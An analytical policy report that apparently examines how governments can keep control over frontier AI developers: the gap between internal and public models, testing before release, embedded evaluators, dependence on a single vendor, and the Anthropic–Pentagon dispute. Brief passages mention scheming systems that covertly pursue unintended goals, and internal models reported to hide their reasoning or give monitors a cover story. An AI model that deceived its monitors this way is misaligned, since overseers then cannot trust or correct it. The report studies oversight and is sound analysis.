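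So many sources are hard to dismiss, and neither firm disputes the gap in the replies that Mills quotes. But the sources are anonymous, and employees who fear a model are more likely than others to call a reporter. The article makes a wide gap between internal and public models in late 2026 very probable, but it gives no scores that would show the gap's size. It also doesn't establish how much the American government knew about the internal models, which matters more for control.

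### Telling a safety hold from hoarding

A firm that spends longer testing a dangerous model will show a wider gap between its internal and public models than a firm that releases it carelessly. Judging firms by this gap alone would therefore make the most careful developer look the most suspect. Since both caution and a bid for power produce a wide gap, its likelihood ratio is probably close to 1 until an assessor knows more about the delay in release.

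A firm's stated concern for safety is not enough reassurance either. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the firm is also responsible for how it uses models itself. Unreleased models were behind the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, so the public can be harmed by a model it has never been able to use.

An assessor can learn more by asking who has access to the model, what it is used for and what the firm has disclosed. Stix and colleagues discuss the first two as "privileged access" and "privileged application", and prioritize two threats. A firm could unknowingly hand its AI research to a scheming system, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, or power could build up inside the firm without outsiders noticing.

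It helps to compare a firm's restrictions on access to a model with the reason it gives for them. If the firm fears that criminals would misuse the model, it can reasonably limit use to its own staff, though it should be willing to admit government evaluators and people who defend networks. A firm that fears it cannot control the model should also restrict its own use, because that danger exists within the firm too. If it keeps the model off sale as uncontrollable but lets it run research unsupervised, the stated reason does not explain its behaviour.

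A firm should disclose that the model exists, its main abilities, when internal use began and the conditions for releasing it. The conditions matter because a temporary hold can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. It is worrying if the firm uses the model mostly to build its successor, because that widens its lead over everyone else, whereas using it to find and fix flaws in other people's software shares some of the benefit with others.

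Judged by these questions, Mythos Preview seems to have been held back mainly for safety. Outside partners had access for defensive work, and Anthropic published a long card. According to *Section 1*, from the notes on the card, cyber capabilities drove the restriction, and Anthropic reviewed the model's behaviour for 24 hours before allowing internal use, which it had never done before. Even if its motives were good, Anthropic gained a growing private advantage by holding the model back. It wrote in the card that its staff had come to use the model broadly, often with more permissions and less human involvement than earlier models had.

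The reported problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was one of control, so it would be revealing to check OpenAI's usage logs for whether the firm had cut back its own use of the model. OpenAI's mathematics model is a mixed case, because the firm shared hundreds of results but kept the system that produced them to itself. None of these models fits the full pattern of hoarding, in which a firm conceals a model, gives only insiders access and uses it mainly for AI research. This is only weakly reassuring, because the public would probably not have heard of a model that fit the pattern.

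### Government testing before release

American evaluators already test some models before release. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give early access to CAISI, a small testing centre in the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had been working with it since 2024, renegotiated their agreements. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards, and that experts from several agencies can take part, sometimes in classified settings.

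CAISI, the institution behind the agreements, is weak. It has no permanent legal standing, as Tom's Hardware notes. It has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and it has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. It has also stopped publishing its research, so outsiders can no longer check its findings in its own publications. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff now report informally to the White House, which critics fear could lead to altered or muted findings.

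Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times the budget, but the leading firms are not based in Britain. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get to test the two firms' new models. Anthropic had now declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. A well-funded evaluator can still lose access when its government has little power over the firm.

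The other American channel is the review under Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026. Commentators disagree about how voluntary it is. TechTarget (2026) doubted that firms seeking federal contracts could really refuse, and *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed the same doubt among the open questions in late July.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as published in the Federal Register, tells agencies to design a "voluntary framework" through which developers "would be able to" offer access (Section 3(b)). Section 3(c) rules out reading the section as authority for compulsory licensing or preclearance, so a firm that declines breaks no law. It may still fear other government action, particularly after the export directive that suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days later. That fear might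 persuade a firm to submit a model that officials have heard of, but is much less likely to do so when they do not know the model exists.

The wording also limits what officials would see, because it grants access for "up to 30 days", and no longer, before a model goes to other trusted partners. If Mythos Preview's partners received it on the day the card appeared, a full 30-day window would have opened on 8 March, 12 days after Anthropic's staff began using the model. Developers may give the government earlier access by asking it to assess a model still under development, but they do not have to.

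The National Security Agency's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so the order would not cover a model that was outstanding at AI research or weapons design but mediocre at hacking. The Congressional Research Service warned Congress in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that gaps would appear if major developers stayed out, officials set narrow criteria, or the review was too short to find the risks.

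Outsiders cannot easily tell whether this has happened. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, the White House finalised the framework in early August and limited it to hacking. It did not publish the text. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under freedom-of-information law and reached an agreement with the administration in September. Even so, the administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

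### Evaluators inside the firm

Testing tied to a model's release doesn't happen if the firm keeps the model internal. Embedded evaluators would avoid this problem by working inside the firm with continuing access to its internal models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed them in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 and committed his firm to accepting them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

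How much this would help the government depends on details that a promise leaves open. An evaluator who reports only to the firm's board leaves the government no better informed. One who needs the firm's permission to speak to officials may not get it when it matters most. The firm could also steer evaluators away from a sensitive project, or end the arrangement after a bad report. To prevent this, evaluators would need a legal right to go to a named official, an employer that the firm could not dismiss, and access to the computing logs, which show large training runs and heavy use even if managers don't mention them.

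Mills's sources describe advanced internal models that hide their reasoning or produce a cover story for the people monitoring them. Even a well-placed evaluator who finds nothing alarming in a model's written reasoning may therefore have learned little about what the model can do.

### Duties to report internal use

A legal duty to disclose would cover firms that do not volunteer information. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed AI laws in the United States and the European Union to see whether they could cover models that never go on sale. In most of them, the word "deploy" could be read more broadly than public or commercial release, and some explicitly included internal use. Regulators might therefore be able to act without a new statute. But a duty that depends on a disputed word could lead to years of litigation, during which a firm can lawfully withhold the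 information.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, is one American law that explicitly addresses internal use. It requires the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Developers must send these every three months by default, but may set another reasonable schedule.

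The firm writes both the assessment and the summary, so officials learn of a danger only if the firm has looked for it. The summaries also go to a state agency, while the Commerce Department and the military have most of the power to act. The three-month interval is another weakness. Epoch's index rises about 4 points in that time at 15 points a year, but would rise about 11 if progress tripled, so a schedule that is adequate now could leave officials a model generation behind. Requiring a report at first internal use, or after a set jump in test scores, would keep up with progress better.

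Stix and colleagues recommend something close to this. They want firms to write a system card before internal use begins and share it with the relevant agencies, alongside rules on which staff may use the model and for what. They drew partly on the rules for dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, which include limits on access and use inside a company. They also suggest that firms offer information in return for energy supplies and help with security. Such a trade would suit a government that cannot pass a law, but it works only while the firm needs what the government offers.

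### Selling every internal model

Cotra's rule that firms must sell to anyone the models they use internally would directly narrow the gap. If firms obeyed, the government and every rival would have access to the same models as the firm, which would make a runaway lead harder to build. The rule would also discourage hoarding, because a firm that wanted to keep a model to itself would have to leave it unused.

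The rule's greatest weakness is that it treats a firm that withholds a model out of caution the same as one that hoards it for advantage. Anthropic would have had to stop using Mythos Preview or sell it to anyone, including people looking for software flaws to exploit. The rule also conflicts with export controls, since "anyone" includes foreign buyers. A firm could obey it and still keep an advantage by charging an enormous price. It could also reserve most of its computers for its own copies, since a million copies doing research inside the firm are worth far more than the few a customer can afford.

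The rule would also need to define "use". A developer has to run a model to test it, so the rule would need a grace period, and firms would do as much real work as they could within it. At 45 points a year, even 30 days amounts to almost 4 points. Cotra accepts that a third party would have to verify compliance. That party would need to know which models the firm was running and for what purpose, the same information that evaluators and reporting duties are meant to provide.

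A narrower rule would require the firm to offer each internal model to the government and to vetted defenders, on the same terms and with as much computing power as its own research teams get. This would keep dangerous models from the general public while giving the government the same capabilities as the firm. But it would not help rival firms, and it would make the government rely even more on the leading firm.

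## How to measure a government's dependence on one vendor

The more a government relies on a firm's models, the more it stands to lose by giving the firm an unwelcome order. Each vendor's share of spending is the easiest measure of this reliance, but it can be badly misleading because AI firms have sold their models to the government for almost nothing. Anthropic offered Claude to federal agencies for $1 under a purchasing scheme called OneGov. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* reports that the health department gave Claude to all its staff in December 2025. At that price, Anthropic's share of the department's spending would have been close to zero even though every employee had its product.

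A better measure is replacement time, which is how long a government would need to restore a function if one vendor stopped supplying it. The vendor might stop because it quarrelled with the government, went bankrupt, or received a government order to shut down.

### A worked example

Suppose a government buys AI from three vendors, which get 50, 30 and 20 per cent of its spending. Economists summarise such shares with a concentration index, the sum of the squared percentages:

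50² + 30² + 20² = 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800

A single vendor would score 10,000, and American competition authorities regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. An official might conclude from the index that the government leans too heavily on vendor A, the largest. Replacement times (invented here) point to a different vendor:

| Function | Vendor | Share of spending | State can manage without it for | Replacement time | Shortfall |
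|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office drafting and search | A | 50% | 2 months | 2 weeks | None |
| Writing software | B | 30% | 3 months | 1 month | None |
| Intelligence analysis | C | 20% | 2 weeks | 9 months | About 8½ months |

The state depends most on vendor C, although it pays C the least. No other vendor has clearance for intelligence analysis, so losing C would leave the state without that function for over eight months longer than it could manage. This shortfall is the time needed to replace the vendor minus the time the state can manage without the function. Officials should report it separately for each function, because an average would hide a large shortfall in one of them.

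A government that concentrates its spending on one vendor can be safer than one that spreads it more evenly. Spending shares of 80, 10 and 10 per cent give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 6,600, but if staff can move every function to another vendor within two weeks, the government doesn't depend much on any vendor.

### How to run a switching test

An assessor should begin with a list of functions rather than contracts. A function is something the state has to keep doing, such as paying pensions or tracking missiles. The people who run each function should say how long they could keep it going without AI, preferably before anyone tells them which vendor is under review.

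The next step is to name the vendor and the model behind each function. This can be difficult because models are often built into other companies' software. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office provides models through several platforms, including Maven Smart System. A list of Maven contracts would name Palantir, the data company that operates the system, but might not mention Anthropic. In March 2026 the Defense Department ordered its contractors to assess and report their reliance on Anthropic, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). The order suggests that the department had no complete list of its own.

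The government should then try to switch. In a good test, an ordinary unit does its normal work on a substitute for a week or more, with the original model turned off. The Pentagon tried something similar in March 2026, when 25 heavy users of AI in five regional commands began comparing models from OpenAI, Google and others. The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says the models responded differently to the same prompts, and users got the best results by varying the prompts for each model. A substitute will therefore look worse than it is if staff simply reuse instructions they wrote for the old model.

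The Pentagon's trial could not measure replacement time because it ran on a platform separate from Maven and so left out the work of rebuilding Maven. The choice of testers also affects the measured time, because heavy users may adapt to a new model faster than their colleagues, but they have the most customised work to rebuild.

Replacement time should be measured until the function is fully restored, not just until the new model is running. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* puts the technical swap at minutes. The replacement still has to pass security reviews, engineers have to reconnect it to other software, and staff have to learn to use it. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, says even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

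Some of this work can overlap. If approval takes six months, rebuilding takes four months during that time, and training takes one month afterward, the replacement time is seven months, not eleven.

The assessor also needs to record any loss of speed or accuracy. Each model makes its own kinds of mistakes, and staff learn to look for them. Kahn worries that people will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones. For some time after a switch, a government should therefore compare the new model's error rates with the old model's on the same tasks.

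Finally, the assessor should check which suppliers the vendors share, because two vendors are not independent if the same event can stop both. OpenAI's models, which replaced Claude in much of the government, are available to agencies through Amazon's cloud, as heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready* explains. Amazon also sells access to Claude, so an agency that buys both models through Amazon could lose both in a single outage or dispute. Palantir and Nvidia create the same risk, because Maven depends on Palantir whichever model it runs, and Nvidia supplies most AI chips.

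The assessor can find these shared points by repeating the exercise with cloud companies, chip makers and integrators (firms that build other companies' models into working systems) in the vendor column. If all three vendors in the example rented computers from one cloud company, the index for the cloud layer would be 10,000.

### How American dependence grew

Claude was the first advanced AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks. Scientific American dates its clearance to late 2024. Its use there expanded after July 2025, when Anthropic announced a $200 million defence contract. By mid-July the Pentagon also had contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*).

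The Pentagon now had four suppliers, which put the concentration index at 2,500 if their contracts were the same size. But according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), Claude was still the only model on classified systems in February 2026, and the other three firms' models were available only on unclassified ones. The index for classified work was therefore 10,000. The military had already used Claude in the January raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, which Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) treats as a sign of how embedded the software was.

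The Pentagon seems to have ended up with only one supplier for this work without anyone deciding that it should. Anthropic was the first to get through a slow clearance process, and staff built their routines around the only model they had. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, has since called relying on one model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic.

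Low prices probably had a similar effect in civilian agencies, because a nearly free tool needs little justification and staff can come to rely on it before anyone plans for its loss. The dispute did not end Anthropic's offer, which the firm extended in September 2026 to 31 October (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*).

The National Security Agency is a harder case, because it wanted a model with no close substitute. In April 2026 the agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Claude Mythos Preview, even though the department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk a month earlier. *NSA Taps Anthropic AI Amid War Dept Risk Warning* (Katz, 2026) relays this from Axios, which cited anonymous sources. Only about 40 organisations had access to the model, and most of them used it to look for flaws in their own systems.

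This reliance made the government's orders more disruptive to its own agencies. After the export directive in June, White House limits cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5, according to DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). Most of the government hardly needed the model, but the NSA had been using it.

### The phase-out of 2026 as a natural test

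On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, after the firm refused to drop its limits on two military uses. Agencies that relied on the products got six months to stop using them. The order was a rare chance to see how long a government takes to replace an AI vendor.

Some civilian agencies switched within days. About 100 engineers at the Treasury had been using Claude to write code, and a spokesman told FedScoop that they moved easily to products from OpenAI and Google. The State Department had built its chatbot, StateChat, to run on several models, so it could drop Claude without losing the service. NASA, however, had no obvious substitute for two chatbots that used Claude, one in a pilot and the other in planning, according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*.

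A government could switch vendors quickly and still end up with a worse tool. The State Department's StateChat moved to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to an internal memo described in NDTV Profit's *US State Department Turns To OpenAI Chatbot* (2026). The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* calls that model outdated. The switch took a few days, but staff had to accept an older model, at least at first.

The military took much longer. In a memo dated 6 March, its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, including from systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that only Davies could grant exemptions. She would consider them only for mission-critical work with no viable alternative, and units had to submit a risk management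 plan. There seems to be no public count of the exemptions she granted. A count would be useful because each exemption would represent a function that the military thought it could not move in time.

Estimates of how long the Pentagon would need to replace Anthropic's products varied widely. In March, Michael said the leading models had very similar workflows and he expected minimal disruption, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic* (2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the products in use against Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

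Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports Michael as saying that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved by 10 September. On 5 October, 220 days after the order and more than a month past the deadline, the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Saunders's estimate was too long for the department as a whole, unless officials hurried the approvals, and Michael was wrong to be confident in the six-month deadline.

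Even the figure of 220 days is uncertain. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department was still using Claude in the week before its statement, including in operations against Iran. Multiple sources said Claude was part of Maven, according to MyJoyOnline's reprint of the BBC's report, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had a reason to claim success. The BBC's sources included contractors and former officials, some of whom may have been describing use outside Maven.

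When an interviewer asked Michael in November whether the Pentagon was using Claude, he said the Pentagon was not using it for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That answer does not rule out other uses, so an assessor should treat seven months as a minimum until the department shows that it has stopped using Claude entirely.

There is little evidence of how much performance the military lost. Reuters reported in March that staff were doing some of Claude's former tasks by hand in Excel, and that developers were frustrated at losing its coding tool and agents. Palantir also had to rebuild parts of Maven. By September, Michael said that Maven's users much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than either.

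An official quoted by Vincent could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems. The official attributed this twelvefold difference to features the government systems lacked, such as the ability to build agents, so the military's unclassified AI portal might have been just as slow with Claude on it. All of this evidence is anecdotal or comes from an official with a stake in the matter, and the Pentagon official who described the March trial declined to share its metrics.

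The phase-out was an easier test than a real break with the company would be, because Anthropic's models kept working throughout. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Trump's order. If Claude had stopped working that weekend, the military would have entered the war without a tool it was relying on, and no other model was ready on its classified networks. The test was also easier because several rivals had models of similar quality, though they may not have had a match for Mythos. One of the BBC's sources said that Pentagon staff kept using Mythos throughout the dispute.

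Part of the seven months reflects reluctance rather than technical difficulty. Some staff complied slowly because they preferred Claude, and the chief information officer of one agency planned to delay in the hope of a settlement. That reluctance is also a kind of dependence, because government employees slowed down a government order to keep a product they liked, without the firm having to do anything.

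### SpaceX and the threat of sudden withdrawal

SpaceX better illustrates what a sudden break might look like. On 5 June 2025, during a public quarrel, President Trump threatened to cancel government contracts with Elon Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would immediately begin decommissioning Dragon, the only American spacecraft then carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. Musk withdrew the threat within hours, after a stranger on his social network advised both men to calm down.

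NASA had tried to avoid this situation by awarding crew contracts to two companies in 2014, up to $4.2 billion to Boeing and up to $2.6 billion to SpaceX. Boeing was the main supplier by contract value, with 62 per cent of the total. But its Starliner malfunctioned on its first crewed flight in 2024 and returned without its two astronauts. That left NASA with one working supplier, SpaceX, whose Dragon eventually brought them home. Without Dragon, NASA would have had to buy seats on Russia's Soyuz, as it had done from 2011 to 2020, or wait for Boeing to fix Starliner.

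Trump's threat to cancel SpaceX's contracts was also hard to carry out, and such a threat gives a government little leverage when it needs the service more than the money. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that the administration had reviewed the contracts and found most vital to NASA and the Pentagon.

A vendor can also affect operations without ending its service. In 2022 Elon Musk declined a Ukrainian request to extend coverage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Ukraine's army depended on Starlink, and no rival network could match its coverage. The following year the Pentagon signed its own contract for Starlink services in Ukraine, which gave it more say over the terms but did not give it a second supplier.

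SpaceX has since become an AI vendor too, by absorbing xAI, the maker of Grok. In May 2026 the Pentagon cleared models or infrastructure from eight companies, including SpaceX, for use on classified networks, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. The Pentagon was reducing its reliance on Anthropic partly by buying from a company it already needed for launches and communications. An assessor who examines each function separately would miss this, and should also add up what the state would lose if one company withdrew from every function at once.

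### Dependence without loss of control

A government can depend completely on a supplier and still control it. A single shipyard in Virginia builds all of the US Navy's aircraft carriers, and replacing it would take many years. Few people worry that the government is losing control of the yard, because the navy is by far its largest customer, the work requires security clearances, and the yard could hardly sell a nuclear-powered carrier to anyone else.

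An assessor should also measure how much the firm needs the state. This includes the share of its revenue that comes from government, the clearances and licences it could lose, and any legal protection it relies on. SpaceX needed launch licences, radio frequencies and NASA's money, which may help explain why Musk backed down so fast.

Anthropic turned out to need the Pentagon's business much less. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* attributes the claim that the exclusion cost Anthropic billions of dollars in lost business to the company, not to any court. But when Anthropic went public on 19 November, it raised $81.3 billion, more than any company before it and about 400 times the value of its 2025 defence contract. A firm with that much private demand can withstand losing the army as a customer more easily than losing the right to sell its models, which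 is why the June export directive had a much faster effect.

When a firm and a state need each other, neither has much reason to start a fight. That makes a sudden withdrawal less likely, but it doesn't fully restore the state's control, because officials may avoid giving orders they would otherwise give. Dependence is most worrying when it becomes less mutual, with the state needing longer to replace the firm while government business shrinks as a share of the firm's revenue.

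A state may also accept dependence knowingly. A military at war may reasonably prefer the best model to the second best, and NASA was better off with Dragon than with no American spacecraft at all. If the choice was deliberate, there should be a record of the accountable official who approved the risk, the estimated time to replace the vendor and the budget for leaving. Davies asked for part of this in March, when she required a plan with every exemption request, but Claude was already embedded by then.

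### Remedies and their costs

The most obvious way to reduce dependence on one vendor is to buy from several independent providers. The Pentagon has been moving this way. On 31 August it added Grok and ChatGPT to Gemini on GenAI.mil, its unclassified portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Each extra vendor needs its own security approval, its own prompts and staff who know its weaknesses. A backup will also become less reliable if nobody uses it, so the government should give it a steady share of real work, perhaps a fifth, even when the main vendor's product is better.

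Having several vendors is little help if they all forbid the same use, because the government then has no supplier for it. An assessor should therefore compare the vendors' terms of use as well as their products. OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, for example, included a ban on domestic mass surveillance and on directing autonomous weapons, close to the limits that Anthropic had insisted on. Other firms in the May agreements have stated similar limits.

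Another remedy is a contractual right to keep running a model after the vendor leaves. In court, the government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov, the version for government use, after deployment. If Anthropic cannot reach a deployed copy, a right to keep using it would protect the state against a sudden refusal. The judges still found a risk, however, because Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to the law firm note *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026).

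At the recent rate of progress on Epoch's index, a frozen model would also be about 15 points behind the best models after a year. It may still be good enough for summarising reports, but not for defending networks against attackers who have newer AI.

Such a right is of little use if the model runs only on the vendor's servers, so the state may also want its own copy of the weights. It would then need chips to run the model, engineers to maintain it and very good security, because anyone who stole the weights would have the model. Vendors would probably charge heavily for handing over their most valuable asset. As a compromise, a trusted third party could hold the copy and release it only if the vendor stopped supplying the state. The government would have to rehearse the handover for it to work in a crisis.

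A government can run open-weight models without a vendor's permission. These models lag the leading ones by only about four months, which limits the performance a government with enough computers would lose by switching. But many of them come from Chinese firms, which a Western military is unlikely to trust. The Pentagon's May agreements included two American developers of open models, Nvidia and Reflection AI, although Reflection had not yet released one.

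The last remedy is in-house capacity. Almost no government could afford to train a frontier model, but governments can employ engineers who know how to move prompts and agents from one vendor to another. They can also keep their own test tasks, with past results, so that they need not rely on a vendor's claims about how well a substitute performs. Some staff should still be able to do the most critical work by hand. Regular days without AI would slow work, but they would maintain those skills and show how long each function can go without a vendor.

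## How to read a refusal of a legal demand

Companies often refuse government demands. They turn down contracts, lobby against bills and sue regulators, and nearly all of them remain under government control. An assessor can conclude little from an AI firm's refusal without knowing what the government demanded, whether the firm had to obey, and what happened afterwards.

### A scale of refusals

There are seven main kinds of refusal, listed here roughly from the most ordinary to the most alarming. The last column is a judgement.

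| Kind of refusal | What the firm does | Lawful? | Evidence of lost control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining contract terms | Turns down a deal or insists on limits | Yes | Almost none |
| Lobbying against a rule | Tries to stop or weaken a rule before it binds | Yes | Almost none |
| Suing while obeying | Asks a court to cancel a demand and complies in the meantime | Yes | None, or slightly reassuring |
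| Slow or partial compliance | Misses deadlines or hands over only part | Sometimes | Weak, but stronger if it continues after a court has ruled |
| Concealment | Hides something it has a duty to disclose | No | Strong |
| Ignoring a final order | Carries on after its appeals have run out | No | Very strong |
| Threatening to withdraw a service or leave the country | Warns that enforcement will cost the state something it needs | Often | Strong if the state backs down |

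A firm moves from lawful contest to defiance when it disobeys an order that is in force. An order can be in force long before it is final. Suppose officials informally ask a firm for its computing logs on Monday, and it lawfully declines. On Friday, a judge orders the firm to hand them over within a week. The same refusal becomes defiance of the state if the firm still has not produced the logs when the week ends and no court has suspended the order.

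A lawsuit can be mildly reassuring, because a firm that sues accepts that a court can settle the matter. Slow compliance is harder to interpret. A firm may need months to search its records, and lawyers routinely negotiate over deadlines. But the test of control includes how quickly the firm complies. If a state orders a firm to shut down a dangerous model at once and the firm takes three months, the state has failed the test even though the firm eventually obeyed.

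Concealment is worse than open refusal in one respect, because officials cannot enforce a duty if they don't know the firm has broken it.

A threat to withdraw a service belongs at the top of the scale, even though it is often legal, because it may persuade officials who need the service not to enforce the law against the firm. A firm that ignores a court order without such leverage can expect enforcement. Threats are also easy to make, and some are bluffs. Musk threatened to decommission the Dragon spacecraft and withdrew the threat within hours. An assessor should ask whether the firm could have carried out the threat and whether the government changed course because of it.

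Only the upper part of the scale is strong evidence that a firm is escaping control. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half of all escaping firms sue the government while obeying it, and 40 per cent of other large firms do the same. The likelihood ratio is 1.25, so a lawsuit raises a 2 per cent probability of lost control to only 2.5 per cent. Now suppose 30 per cent of escaping firms ignore a final order, but only 0.5 per cent of other large firms do. The ratio is 60, so ignoring the order raises the probability from 2 to 55 per cent.

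The government's response to a refusal is also evidence. The state shows that it is in control if marshals enforce the order the next week, and that it is not if the deadline passes and nothing happens. An assessor should therefore record each demand's legal basis and deadline, what the firm did, and what the government did next. The record should include demands that officials quietly dropped, since a firm that has become too important to confront may never have to refuse anything.

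### Apple and the FBI as a baseline

Apple's dispute with the FBI in 2016 shows how far a company can resist an order without defying the state. In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI recovered a locked iPhone that one of the attackers had used. On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would let investigators guess the passcode without the phone erasing its data. She relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue the orders they need to make their other orders work.

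Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, publicly opposed the order the same day. The order gave Apple five business days to object, and the judge later extended the deadline to 26 February. Apple asked the court to cancel the order on 25 February. It argued that Congress had never given judges this power, that forcing it to write code violated its freedom of speech, and that the software would endanger every iPhone if it leaked. Writing the software would take six to ten staff up to four weeks. The government replied that it wanted help with one phone, under a valid warrant, from a company that had designed its products to resist such warrants. Meanwhile, a judge in Brooklyn refused a similar request in a drugs case.

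The dispute ended without a decision. The day before a hearing in March, the government said an outside party had shown it another way into the phone. It dropped the case on 28 March, 41 days after the order. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the FBI had not asked all its own specialists and their contractors for help before going to court, and that one contractor had been close to a solution.

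Apple was one of the world's most valuable companies, and its refusal was fierce by the standards of 2016, but it used only lawful means to contest the order. Similar conduct by an AI firm should therefore be treated as very weak evidence that the firm is moving beyond its government's control. The case doesn't show that Apple would have obeyed a final order, because Apple never received one. The New York Times reported during the dispute that some Apple engineers were considering resigning rather than writing the software. Even if a company's managers intend to comply with an order to create something, they need skilled people who agree to do the work.

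### Two restrictions and one deadline

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best-documented refusal by an AI firm, because two courts examined it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But its terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human making the decision.

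In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a wider rollout of Claude. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause into all the department's AI contracts.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the firm's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

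The California court saw a contradiction between the two threats, because one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other treated it as a danger. A government can believe both about a supplier that it needs but does not trust. But the Pentagon later gave the court reason for suspicion. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of its designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

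Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and barred every military contractor from doing any business with the firm. He signed the formal determination on 3 March.

Anthropic sued on 9 March, in California and in Washington, using a route that Congress had provided. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that the 2018 procurement law behind one of the designations gives an excluded supplier 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic filed its petition within five days.

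### What each side argued

The Pentagon mainly argued that Congress and the courts already decide what the military may lawfully do, that elected leaders choose among the lawful options, and that a company adding its own limits gains a veto over military operations that no voter gave it. In April, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche made the same point in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, writing that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

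Michael also raised practical worries. He said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested the military could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the restrictions. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record linked this to the raid that captured Venezuela's president, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael said the episode made him worry that the firm might make its software stop working. The government also argued that Anthropic could secretly train its moral views into future versions of Claude.

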